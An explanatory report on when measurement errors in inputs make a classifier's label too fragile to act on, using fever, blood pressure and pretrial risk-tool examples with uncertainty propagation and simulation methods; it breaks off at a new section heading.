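# Measurement uncertainty and model predictions: when a classification is too fragile to act on

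## What makes a classification fragile?

A classifier uses measurements or records to assign a case to a category, such as fever or no fever, pass or fail, high risk or low risk. Those measurements or records may be wrong. A classification is fragile when an ordinary error in them could easily have produced it, so that anyone who acts on the classification may be acting on the error. Laboratories have long dealt with this problem, and it now also arises with the statistical models that sort patients, loan applicants and arrested people.

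Suppose that a temperature of 38.0 °C or more counts as a fever, and that a clinical thermometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C, meaning that its readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. One patient's reading is 38.1 °C and another's is 39.2 °C, so both are labelled "fever". If the errors follow a bell curve and the nurse has no other information, there is roughly a one in six chance that the first patient's true temperature is below 38.0 °C. For the second patient's label to be wrong, the reading would have to be more than 1.2 °C too high, over twelve times the standard uncertainty, which does not happen with a working thermometer. Someone who sees only the label can't tell which patient's classification is more likely to be wrong.

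*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), a European guide to models that read pulse signals from wearable sensors, describes a clinician who will start a drug if some quantity exceeds a limit. Given only a single value above the limit, the clinician can conclude only that the true value is more likely than not to exceed it. Given an interval that contains the true value with 95% probability, the clinician can treat with confidence if the whole interval lies above the limit. If the interval straddles the limit, measuring again or finding a better instrument may be wiser. But if the "95%" interval contains the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician will be too sure.

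### The basic terms

An *input* is a measured or recorded fact about a case that the model uses, such as a temperature or a count of prior convictions. The *score* is the number the model computes from the inputs, and the *cutoff* is the score at which the category changes. In the thermometer example, the only input is the reading, which is also the score. Most classifiers combine several inputs, and their *decision boundary* is the set of combinations of input values at which the score equals the cutoff.

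Hypertension is an example of a classification with two inputs, systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Under the European guidelines that Harris and colleagues use, a person is hypertensive if the systolic pressure is at least 140 mmHg or the diastolic pressure is at least 90 mmHg. An equivalent score is the larger of systolic minus 140 and diastolic minus 90, with a cutoff of zero. On a graph with one pressure on each axis, the decision boundary is a corner, with one edge at systolic 140 and the other at diastolic 90.

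The *margin* is the distance of a case from the cutoff, in score units, or from the decision boundary, in input units. The first fever patient has a margin of 0.1 °C and the second a margin of 1.2 °C. A margin means little until one compares it with the *standard uncertainty*, the standard deviation that describes how far a measured value may lie from the true one. Dividing the margin by the standard uncertainty, both in score units, gives the *margin ratio*. With a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C, the ratio is 1 for the first patient and 12 for the second. Uncertainty is different from error. A reading of 38.1 °C may be exactly right and so have zero error, but the nurse cannot know that, and the uncertainty is still 0.1 °C. Product standards may instead limit the error of any individual reading, as ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Electronic Thermometer for Intermittent Determination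 of Patient Temperature* (2026) does, and users then have to derive the standard uncertainty from that limit.

Measurement errors can be random or systematic, and the difference is important near a cutoff. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines *random error* as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, and *systematic error* as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging ten readings shrinks the random part to about a third, provided the errors are independent, but it doesn't correct the error of a thermometer that always reads 0.3 °C too high. Ten readings from that thermometer might average 38.1 °C when the patient's temperature is 37.8 °C. A nurse who knows about the fault can subtract it, but one who doesn't will only become more confident in the wrong label by repeating the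 measurement. The patient at 39.2 °C has a fever either way, since the corrected figure is 38.9 °C.

Court records contain both kinds of error. A clerk who mistypes a date makes a random error. A database that recorded every dismissed charge as a conviction would raise the score of everyone with a dismissed charge, and a second lookup would return the same wrong entry. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that the datasets behind pretrial risk tools can contain numerous measurement biases and errors, so users cannot assume that mistakes in such records cancel out.

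The *flip probability* is the probability that the same model would assign a different category if it were given the true inputs instead of the measured ones. A classification is *fragile* if its flip probability is too high for the decision that rests on it. Fragility therefore depends on the decision as well as the measurement. For example, a one in six chance of a flip is no reason to withhold a glass of water and a second reading, but it might be too high to justify cancelling an operation.

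The flip probability is harder to read off than the margin, but it is a better measure of fragility because two cases with the same margin can differ in how easily they flip. Suppose two people have blood pressures of 137/87 and 137/70, and each pressure has a standard uncertainty of 3 mmHg, with independent errors. Both people have a score of minus 3 on the score above, so both have a margin of 3. The person at 137/70 becomes hypertensive only if the true systolic pressure is at least 140, which has a probability of about 16%. For the person at 137/87, either pressure could reach its threshold, so the probability rises to about 29%. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) makes the general point that the shortest distance to the boundary does not determine how robust a prediction is, because robustness also depends on the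 shape of the boundary around the case and the direction in which the inputs are most uncertain.

### Input, model and outcome uncertainty

People who call a label "uncertain" may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ as well.

*Input uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the label would change if someone corrected the inputs. The model stays fixed, and only the facts about the case are in doubt, so checking the record or measuring again reduces the uncertainty. In this report, this is the kind of uncertainty that makes a classification fragile.

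*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the label would be different if the developers had trained the model on other data or chosen another type of model, with the facts of the case unchanged. Two models with similar overall accuracy can give the same person substantially different risk estimates, and checking that person's file will not show which estimate is better.

*Outcome uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the predicted event will happen. It remains even with a perfect record and a well-made model. When events are rare, predictions that they will happen are often wrong. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), "high risk for violence" labels in current use are right for 8 to 17% of the people who receive them.

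The fever rule has almost no model uncertainty because doctors set the cutoff by convention. Some simple thresholds have more. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compares a legal limit on mercury in water, which is given, with the brightness threshold that analysts use to pick out clouds in satellite images. Analysts base the cloud threshold on experience with earlier images, so their choice adds its own uncertainty.

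Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty for trained models. One, uncertainty in the new input data, falls under input uncertainty. Three others, the choice of model, the estimates of its parameters and errors in the training data, fall under model uncertainty because each affects the model the developers end up with. The fifth, which they call class assignment uncertainty, arises when cases from different classes can have identical inputs, so that the inputs cannot determine the class. This is a large part of outcome uncertainty in a forecasting tool, since two people with the same age and record can behave differently after release.

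They group errors in the training data with errors in new inputs, since both are properties of the measuring system. That makes sense for someone trying to improve the instruments. Separating the two is more useful for a person who already has a label, because they can contest an entry in their own file but can do very little about the files of the thousands of people in the training data.

Machine learning researchers often divide uncertainty into *aleatoric*, which comes from chance, and *epistemic*, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the sources, including measurement error, are too varied to fit this division in every case. For example, a wrongly recorded conviction is random noise to a developer looking at thousands of files, but it is also a gap in knowledge about one person that a clerk might resolve in an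 afternoon.

### A probability near one half

Whether a classification is fragile depends on uncertainty in the inputs. A score's distance from 50% reflects uncertainty about the outcome, so a score close to 50% isn't necessarily fragile and one far from 50% isn't necessarily safe.

Suppose a tool estimates the risk that a person will miss court and labels anyone at 50% or above "high risk". Anna and Ben both score 55%. A clerk has checked every entry in Anna's record against the original court files. Ben's record includes an unchecked missed court date that may belong to another man with the same name, and without it he would score 44%. If there is a one in three chance that the entry is false, Ben's flip probability, the chance that correcting his record would change his label, is also one in three. Anna's is close to zero, so only Ben's classification is fragile. Anna still has a 45% chance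 of appearing in court, but correcting her record is very unlikely to change her label.

The usual summaries of a model's output do not show this fragility. Bilson and colleagues distinguish a model's confidence, which is the probability of the category it selects, from its uncertainty, which is often measured by entropy. On a scale from zero (certainty) to one (all categories equally likely), a split of 55 to 45 has an entropy of about 0.99. If the tool assumes each record is correct, that figure is the same for Anna and Ben. Averaging over Ben's two possible records does not reveal the problem either, because the resulting risk is about 51%, still above the cutoff.

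Checking whether similar inputs get the same label is a better test of fragility, but it is also insufficient. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) proposes a measure that equals one when every neighbouring set of inputs gets the same label and zero when a move to any neighbour changes it. This measure detects cases near a boundary, but it cannot distinguish Anna from Ben if their entries are identical, because their neighbours are then identical too. They differ in how likely it is that the truth lies at one of those neighbours, and that information comes from the clerk's check, not the model. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 5* reasonably asks the makers of criminal justice risk tools to report error bars or confidence intervals, because a score or a risk level alone does not show how reliable it is. But an interval that reflected only model uncertainty would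 still be the same for Anna and Ben.

People can also mistake a fragile classification for a safe one. A classification with a score of 90% is fragile if there is a serious chance that staff have pulled the wrong person's file.

### Pretrial risk tools

A pretrial risk tool scores an arrested person's chance of missing court or of a new arrest before trial. A widely used American example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Four states have adopted it statewide and many counties elsewhere use it, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, the organisation that helps courts use the tool. The PSA converts nine facts about age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearance into points, and the points into two scores from 1 to 6 and a present-or-absent "violence flag", as APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains. The judge makes the release decision,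 and the PSA does not recommend one. But each local system must adopt a table that matches scores to conditions of release, so a change of score can change what happens to the person.

One point on a Kentucky checklist could determine whether state law recommended releasing a defendant without money bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist, which the state used from March 2011 to July 2013 and which had twelve questions and a maximum of 24 points. Scores of 6 to 13 were "moderate risk" and scores of 14 or more were "high risk". Judges saw only the category, so they could not tell a score of 14 from a score of 24. In June 2011 the legislature passed a law that recommended release without money bail for people at low and moderate risk but made no recommendation for people at high risk. One question asked whether the defendant had "verified sufficient means of support", and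 a "no" added one point. A defendant with 13 points from the other questions would have lost the recommendation if nobody confirmed their job.

The economist Alex Albright used this cutoff to measure the recommendation's effect, because cases with the highest moderate scores received it and cases with similar scores just over the line did not. Release without money bail became more common just below the cutoff and did not change just above it. McKay puts the increase at 50%, but the abstract of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gives 30 to 40% for marginal cases, which is the safer figure to use. Even the lower estimate is a large effect for a one-point difference in score.

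Money bail can leave the person scored in jail. McKay describes a Kentucky man, Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and those in jail are more likely to plead guilty. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) reviews research on this last effect, including interviews with 23 defendants who had pleaded guilty. For some of them, a plea was the quicker way out of jail. Detention and conviction are also correlated in New York data. That could be because judges detain people who face stronger evidence, so other researchers have used differences in leniency between judges to isolate the effect of detention, and most reach similar conclusions.

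## How is the uncertainty of the inputs compared with the distance to the boundary?

A conviction count and a risk score are in different units, so knowing that the count may be off by one is not enough to tell whether the label could change. The usual method converts each input's uncertainty into score units and combines the results into a standard uncertainty for the score, which is then used to calculate the margin ratio and the flip probability.

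### The calculation for a linear score

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear score, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = b + w·x

Here s is the score, x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The expression w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. If t is the cutoff, the margin is |s − t|. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, has this form when the score is the *log-odds*. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of zero correspond to a risk of 50%, and positive values to higher risks.

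An error in an input changes the score by the error times the input's weight. If each conviction has a weight of 0.30 and a database shows one conviction too many, the score is 0.30 too high. Each input therefore contributes its standard uncertainty times its weight to the uncertainty of the score. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. Contributions of 0.3 and 0.4, for example, combine to 0.5 rather than 0.7.

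Errors that tend to push the score the same way cancel less often, and the general formula allows for this:

variance of s = wᵀΣw

The symbol Σ is a square table with one row and one column for each input. The diagonal holds the variance of each input's error, which is the square of its standard uncertainty. The other cells hold the covariances. Each is the correlation between two errors times their two standard uncertainties. The superscript T means that the weights are written as a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number. For two inputs, the formula is the sum of squares above plus twice the product of the two weights and the covariance. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994) calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty, and laboratories everywhere usually use it.

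The two quantities of interest are then

margin ratio = |s − t| / √(wᵀΣw)

flip probability = Φ(−margin ratio)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A margin ratio of 0 gives a flip probability of 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 16%, and a ratio of 2 gives about 2%. Only one tail of the curve counts because an error in the other direction moves the true score further from the cutoff.

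The flip formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and average zero, and that the recorded values are the best estimates of the true ones. Knowing how common each true value is in the population can change those estimates, and so change how large a margin one should require.

The same calculation works whether an expert chose the weights or a computer learned them. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, treats the trained model as a fixed function and applies the standard propagation formula to it. According to the review, the formula is accurate only if the input errors are normally distributed and the model is roughly linear over the range of those errors. A linear score meets the second condition exactly, but strongly curved models may need simulation.

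### Where the uncertainties come from

Taylor and Kuyatt describe two ways to estimate the numbers in Σ. A *Type A* evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations, such as the standard deviation of a nurse's readings on the same patient. A *Type B* evaluation uses any other relevant information, including earlier data, calibration reports and the manufacturer's specifications. They warn that a Type A estimate from a few readings isn't necessarily better than a well-founded Type B estimate.

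If a manufacturer guarantees only that a thermometer is never wrong by more than *a*, Taylor and Kuyatt treat every error within those limits as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of *a*/√3. If the errors follow a bell curve and the limits cover almost all of them, the standard uncertainty is about *a*/3. This choice can matter a good deal near a cutoff. For the patient with a reading of 38.1 °C, limits of ±0.2 °C would give a margin ratio of about 0.9 on the first assumption and 1.5 on the second.

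Court records have no manufacturer, and looking up the same database twice mostly returns the same errors. The nearest equivalent to a calibration is an audit, in which staff draw a sample of files and compare the database entries with the original court documents. Medical researchers do something similar when they weigh some of the people who have reported their own weight. Suppose, to invent an example, that auditors check 200 files and find the following:

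| Recorded count compared with the court file | Convictions | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Two too many | 20 | 0 |
| One too many | 20 | 25 |
| Correct | 120 | 150 |
| One too few | 20 | 25 |
| Two too few | 20 | 0 |

The errors average zero, with a standard uncertainty of 1 for convictions and 0.5 for missed court dates. An uncertainty of 1 is large for a count. If no count were wrong by more than one, every count would have to be wrong to produce it. In a real audit the average error would probably not be zero, and Taylor and Kuyatt recommend correcting for every recognised systematic effect before calculating the remaining uncertainty. The figures would also vary with the record, since a record with no convictions cannot overstate their number.

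An audit can also show whether errors occur together. If staff merge the files of two men with the same name, one man's record may show both the other's convictions and his missed court dates, so the two errors are positively correlated. The JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) includes any applicable correlations in the information needed for the calculation, and warns that leaving out dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions about whether an item meets a limit.

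### An invented pretrial tool

Consider an invented tool that predicts whether a person will miss court:

log-odds = −1.4 + 0.30 × convictions + 0.40 × missed court dates + 0.05 × (30 − age)

A person who scores at or above the cutoff of 0 is "high risk". A 24-year-old with three recorded convictions and one recorded missed court date scores −1.4 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.20, which is a risk of 55% and a margin of 0.20 above the cutoff.

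We can estimate the flip probability from the uncertainties in the invented audit if we assume that the errors are independent and treat age as known. Convictions contribute 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 to the uncertainty of the score, and missed dates contribute 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. The variance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the standard uncertainty is its square root, 0.36. The margin ratio is therefore 0.20/0.36, or 0.55, and the flip probability is about 29%. If the 24-year-old had five recorded convictions, the score would be 0.80 and the risk 69%. With the same uncertainty, the margin ratio would be 2.2 and the flip probability about 1%.

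Correlation between the errors changes the flip probability somewhat. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.25, which adds 2 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.06 to the variance and raises the flip probability to about 32%. A negative correlation would lower the probability. This might happen if clerks sometimes entered a missed court date as a conviction, making one count too high and the other too low.

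| Situation of the 24-year-old with three convictions | Uncertainty of score | Margin ratio | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.36 | 0.55 | 29% |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 32% |
| Errors correlated at −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 22% |
| Missed dates verified, convictions not | 0.30 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Convictions verified, missed dates not | 0.20 | 1.00 | 16% |

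The last two rows assume independent errors and a check that confirms the recorded count.

### Which record to check first

A clerk who has time to check only one input can use the same calculation to choose which. Of the total variance of 0.13, convictions account for 0.09, or 69%, and missed court dates for 0.04, or 31%, so the clerk should start with the convictions. They contribute more to the variance even though each one adds only 0.30 to the score, compared with 0.40 for a missed date, because the number of convictions is less reliable in this example. Age is hardly worth checking, since even a standard uncertainty of one year would add only 0.0025 to the variance.

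If the clerk confirms three convictions, the flip probability falls from 29% to 16%. If the clerk finds two instead, the score would be −0.10 and the label would change, but the new label would also be fragile because the missed dates are still uncertain. If the clerk finds four, the score would be 0.50 and the margin ratio 2.5, which would put the person firmly on the high-risk side of the cutoff.

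When errors are correlated, part of the variance can't be assigned to either input alone. With a correlation of 0.5, that part is 0.06 of a total variance of 0.19. Checking one count then also provides some information about the other, since a clerk who finds another man's conviction in the file has reason to doubt the missed court date too. It may be sensible to check the missed date first if the court's own calendar can confirm it in a minute and an out-of-state conviction takes a week to confirm.

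### Counts cannot be off by a third

The bell curve allows the 24-year-old to have 2.6 convictions, which is impossible. Counts are better handled by going through the possible true values one by one. With one missed date, one fewer conviction lowers the score from 0.20 to −0.10 and changes the label. Removing the missed date instead lowers the score to −0.20, which also changes the label. If the missed date were false but there were also one more conviction, the score would be 0.10 and the label would stay the same.

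If the two errors are independent, we can calculate the probability of each combination from the invented audit. The missed-date count has a 75% chance of being right, and the label then changes if the convictions are overstated, which has a 20% chance. This case contributes 15%. The missed date has a 12.5% chance of being false, and the label then changes unless the convictions are understated, which adds another 10%. If the record omits a missed date, the score is high enough that correcting even two false convictions only lowers it to 0, which still counts as high risk. The total flip probability is therefore 25%, fairly close to the 29% from the formula.

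The agreement can be much worse when only one entry is in doubt. Suppose the missed date and two of the three convictions are certain, but there is a 30% chance that the third conviction belongs to another man. The flip probability is then 30%. The error has a standard deviation of 0.46 convictions, so the formula gives a margin ratio of about 1.5 and a flip probability of 7%. Part of the discrepancy arises because the error no longer averages zero, but correcting for that raises the formula's result to only 21%.

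Suppose instead that all three recorded convictions are genuine and there is a 30% chance that the database has missed a fourth. The standard deviation is the same, so the formula again gives 7%. But the true flip probability is zero, because another conviction can only move the score further above the cutoff. The standard uncertainty alone is not enough to tell these two people apart. For short criminal records, listing the doubtful entries and the label the model would give without each one is easier and more accurate than using the bell curve.

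### Does a trained model already allow for record errors?

A statistician might object that errors in the records shouldn't count as a further source of doubt, because the developers trained the model on records with errors in them, so it predicts what happens to people with a given *recorded* history. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that about 55% of the people to whom it gives a 55% risk do miss court. That figure is correct for the group even though some of those people had false convictions in their files and others had convictions missing.

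This objection has a good mathematical basis. Random errors in an input weaken its apparent relationship with the outcome, so training gives that input a smaller weight. Suppose the true number of convictions has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, the recording errors have a variance of 1, and both follow bell curves. In ordinary linear regression, the weight shrinks to 4/5 of what it would be with perfect records, and logistic regression behaves similarly. This shrinkage makes the predictions right on average. People with five recorded convictions have only 4.4 real ones on average, so a model that gave each recorded conviction its full weight would exaggerate their risk.

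According to Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, the objection holds when a model is used in the setting where it was trained, or in one with a similar degree of input error. In those settings, a model with error-prone inputs can still give valid predictions. In an earlier simulation that supports this, reported in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) generated data for a million people, added random error to the only input, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The model separated people with and without the outcome less well than a model with exact inputs, but its predicted risks remained calibrated.

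The objection is therefore right about the 55% as a forecast for the group. Lowering it to allow for ordinary record errors would count those errors twice. But the flip probability concerns the label one person would receive if someone corrected the record, and a calibrated forecast does not determine that label. The forecast can also fail, because the conditions in the 2022 paper are hard to meet.

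### When errors change between training and use

Developers often train a model on carefully collected data, but busy staff later use it with rougher measurements. For example, researchers may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a clinic takes one. These differences are called *predictor measurement heterogeneity*. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) credits Pajouheshnia and colleagues with the first paper to treat measurement error as an obstacle to moving a model from one setting to another. Their case study was the diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot.

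In 2019, Luijken and colleagues measured how errors in the inputs affect predictions, using 432 simulated scenarios, each repeated 10,000 times. They used the *calibration slope*, which is the factor by which the predicted log-odds must be multiplied to match what happened. A slope of 1 is ideal. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too close to the average if it is above 1. In the model with one input, the slope stayed at 1 when the random error was the same in training and use. When the inputs were less precise in use, the median slope fell to 0.38. At that slope, a person with a predicted risk of 88% would have a real risk of about 68%.

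These conditions were severe, with errors in the less precise data that varied as much as the true values or twice as much. The effects were smaller when the model had a second input that did not change. Court databases may not distort risk scores by the same amount, but a tool moved to a county with worse records will still tend to give predictions that are too extreme.

Systematic changes have a different effect. When Luijken and colleagues added a constant to the input when the model was used but not when it was trained, the model consistently overestimated risk, while its ability to rank people hardly changed. The database that records dismissed charges as convictions would have this effect if the fault began after training. If the training data had the same fault, training would already have adjusted the model for it, at least on average.

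*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) argues that a model that works for new patients may not work under new measurement practices, such as a change in how often staff take readings, and that researchers should test for both. Criminal records probably raise a similar problem. A county that schedules more hearings gives people more chances to miss one, so the same number of missed court dates may mean different things in two counties.

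Whether this affects decisions depends on the cutoff. In a 2022 paper, Luijken and colleagues examined a model that predicts diabetes over six years from age, body mass index and two blood tests. They took data on 15,464 people whose body mass index came from a medical examination, then simulated what would happen if people reported their own height and weight. The model's ability to rank people barely changed. In extreme cases the model overestimated risk by a factor of about 1.5, but the average predicted risk was only around 1%, so they thought clinical decisions were unlikely to change. The same factor would matter far more for a person with a true risk of 40% if the cutoff were 50%.

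### When errors differ between people

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong for identifiable groups. Suppose half the people with a score of 55% come from a county with accurate electronic records and half from a county that often merges files. Their real risk might be 62% in the first county, because nearly all the recorded convictions are genuine, and 48% in the second, because many are not. The average is still 55%, so a test on the pooled data would not detect the error. But the score puts people from the second county above the cutoff when their real risk as a group is below it.

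The weights cannot correct for this if the model has no information about the quality of each record. Staff can at least record the difference in Σ by entering a larger uncertainty for records from the second county. The flip probabilities then differ even when the scores are identical. The calculation distinguishes Anna, whose record a clerk had checked, from Ben, whose record contained a doubtful entry, in the same way.

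The quality of a record can depend on the outcome, which statisticians call *differential* error. Luijken and colleagues (2019) give the example of doctors who adopt a model based on self-reported weight and then start weighing patients when they suspect disease. When they simulated more precise measurement for people who later had the outcome, the model ranked people slightly better, but the calibration slope rose to 1.29. Something similar could happen if pretrial staff searched harder for old cases whenever a defendant seemed likely to abscond.

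### When a check could remove the error

A perfectly calibrated score can still conceal errors that a clerk could find in an afternoon. For example, the 24-year-old's third conviction may belong to someone else. Suppose that, among all people with such a record, the doubtful conviction is genuine for 70%, who have a 58% risk of missing court, and false for 30%, who have a 48% risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 48 = 55%, exactly as the model predicts. A check would identify the 30% who belong below the cutoff. If being above it means a night in jail, then without the check these people would be jailed because of a conviction that isn't theirs, even though the forecast is right on average.

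Developers could instead try to correct the model for measurement error. One method, regression calibration, uses a smaller study with both exact and error-prone measurements to estimate the true inputs, then fits the model to those estimates. According to *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (2025), researchers rarely apply such corrections, largely because the smaller studies are expensive. When they use a study from another population, they must also assume that part of the relationship between true and measured values is the same in both populations, which they cannot test directly. Correcting the model would improve its weights, but it would still be unclear whether the third conviction belongs to the 24-year-old.

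The objection still raises a difficulty, because the flip probability describes what the existing model would do with the true inputs, but developers may have fitted that model to unverified ones. A verified conviction is stronger evidence than an unverified one, and the model gives both the same weight. In the 2019 simulations with one input, Luijken and colleagues found a median calibration slope of 3.1 when the input was measured more precisely in use than in development, so the predictions were much too close to the average. Because half the simulated people had the outcome, moving the predictions away from the average to correct them would have left everyone on the same side of a 50% cutoff. With a 70% cutoff, however, a person with a predicted risk of 60% would have been given the wrong label, because their real risk would have been about 78%.

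How much this matters depends on the purpose of the label. If a court's rule awards points for convictions rather than database entries, a person with two convictions is entitled to the points for two, and the flip probability measures the chance that the rule has been misapplied. If the court wants the best available forecast, correcting the entry is not enough, because developers would also have to recalibrate the tool on verified records before staff relied on verified inputs.

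## Does the comparison still work for complex models?

Comparing the margin with the input uncertainty still makes sense for a complex model, but the linear formula can be badly wrong. The formula assumes that the slope of the score, which is how much the score changes per unit of each input, stays the same across the range of the input error. In a decision tree or a neural network, the score can jump or bend within that range.

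A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, so its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. Suppose a court uses an invented tree that rates people as high risk if they have two or more missed court dates, or if they are under 25 and have at least four convictions. The 24-year-old with three recorded convictions and one missed date is therefore low risk. A tiny change in either count doesn't change the output, so both slopes are zero and the formula gives a flip probability of zero. But one unrecorded missed date or one unrecorded conviction would make this person high risk. At the error rates in the invented audit, the record has a 12.5% chance of omitting a missed date and, in the other 87.5% of cases, a 20% chance of omitting a conviction. The true flip probability is therefore 12.5% + 17.5% = 30%.

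The formula can also fail when the score curves. Both low and high levels of potassium in the blood are dangerous, so suppose a model scores patients by the squared distance of their potassium from 4.25 mmol/L and flags anyone outside the range 3.5 to 5.0. A patient has a reading of exactly 4.25 from a test with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. The slope is zero at the bottom of the curve, so the formula again gives a flip probability of zero, but the real chance that the patient's level is outside the range is about 13%. The formula can also overstate the flip probability if the score is steep at the recorded inputs but levels off before it reaches the cutoff.

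### Simulating the errors

The usual alternative is to try out many possible errors and see what the model does with them:

1. For each uncertain input, write down the true values that are plausible given the record, and how probable each one is. An audit or a calibration report can supply these figures.
2. Draw one value for each input at random. Draw inputs with correlated errors together.
3. Run the same model on the drawn values and note the label.
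4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 1,000 times.
5. Divide the number of draws in which the label changed by the total number of draws. The result estimates the flip probability.

Laboratories use the same approach, called a Monte Carlo method, to find the uncertainty of a calculated quantity. The standard guide is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), also published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008). It says that the approach applies to "arbitrary models" with a single output and to inputs with any specified distribution, so the approach still works when the score changes nonlinearly or abruptly with its inputs.

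The estimate has its own sampling error. If the flip probability is p and there are N draws, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 draws and a flip rate of 10%, that is about one percentage point, so the true probability is probably between 8% and 12%. Four times as many draws would halve the error. Rare flips take more draws to detect, since a label that never changes in 1,000 draws could still have a flip probability of 0.3%.

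More draws don't improve the error rates that go into the simulation. For the tree above, 1,000 draws would give 30% with a standard error of 1.4 points. But the audit covered only 200 files, which contributes a standard error of about 3 points regardless of the number of draws. Staff can reduce that error by auditing more files.

With two uncertain counts, anyone can check the 15 possible combinations by hand. Twenty counts with five possible values each would have about 95 trillion. A simulation with 1,000 draws would be just as accurate as before, because the standard error does not depend on the number of inputs.

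### Known errors in a search for quasars

Astronomers are better placed than courts to run such simulations because their catalogues often give an uncertainty for every measurement. Shy, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Measurement Error in Astronomical Object Classification*, searched for distant quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, among about 1.86 million objects. Their inputs were six colours, each the difference in brightness between two filters. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, labelled 11,847 objects as distant quasars when fitted as if the measurements were exact. The researchers then made 500 copies of the data with random errors added, fitted a new forest to each copy and averaged the results. Of the 11,847 objects, 3,146 (27%) lost the label, and 936 others gained it.

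Nobody knows the true labels of these objects, so the changes may or may not be corrections. Among objects that astronomers had already identified, allowing for measurement error barely changed accuracy. The share of real quasars that the forest correctly labeled fell from 82.3% to 82.1%, and the share of its quasar labels that were right fell from 88.6% to 88.4%. A developer who looked only at these figures would have had no reason to suspect that so many individual labels could change.

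Shy and colleagues refitted the forest each time, so the 27% is not a flip rate for a fixed model. They also used larger errors than a flip probability requires, because they simulated a second measurement. If the first reading is the only information, a second reading varies around it with twice the variance that the true value does. For a case with a margin ratio of 1, doubling the variance raises the flip probability from 16% to 24%. Finally, they compared one forest with an average of 500, so some labels may have changed only because averaging smooths out the chance variation in a single fit.

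Keeping the model fixed would also have taken much less computing time. On a laptop, training and testing the forest took 673 seconds per repetition, while labeling the 1.86 million objects took 14 seconds. Without parallel processing, all 500 repetitions would take about four days, whereas running one trained forest on 500 altered copies of the data would take about two hours.

They also drew the error in each colour independently, which is a problem because neighbouring colours share a filter. If the reading through the middle filter is wrong, one colour comes out too high and the next too low. It would be better to add errors to the original brightness readings and recalculate the colours. The same problem could easily arise elsewhere, such as in a court simulation, where one entry may count as both a conviction and a violent conviction. The simulation should therefore remove a doubtful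 conviction from the file and recalculate every input that depends on it.

### Tree models for noisy inputs

Developers can also build a model that allows for input error. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, adapted BART, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their version, meBART, treats the true inputs as unknown and estimates them together with the trees. The user has to supply the size of the measurement error.

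They tested meBART on simulated data with one input, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 and a measurement error of 0.1. They tried four relationships between input and outcome, with 100 data sets in all, and meBART had the lowest median error of five methods at recovering each relationship. But when the test inputs also contained errors, it predicted only about as well as ordinary BART. The results on real data were similar. meBART had a mean squared error of 60.0 in predicting body mass index from the exercise that 809 people reported, and BART had 61.0, with standard errors of more than 3. meBART did slightly worse than BART in predicting how quickly 375 transplant patients recovered.

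One of the simulations helps explain this. The outcome is −1 if the true input is below zero and 1 otherwise, plus some noise. Suppose the recorded input is −0.05. A model that has learned the true relationship perfectly will predict −1 from this value. But given the spread of the inputs and the size of the errors, the true input has a 32% chance of being above zero, so the best prediction is about −0.36. A model trained on noisy inputs learns to predict something close to that directly, whereas a user of the first model would have to run it on many plausible true inputs and average the results.

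In those same runs, the sign of the prediction changes 32% of the time. A model like meBART could therefore be useful for judging fragility even if it forecasts no better, because developers fit it to estimates of the true inputs and it should give sensible results for a corrected record. McCoy and colleagues describe a version for yes-or-no outcomes, but the tests above all involved predicting a number. It is still unclear how well the approach works near a cutoff.

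### The robust radius

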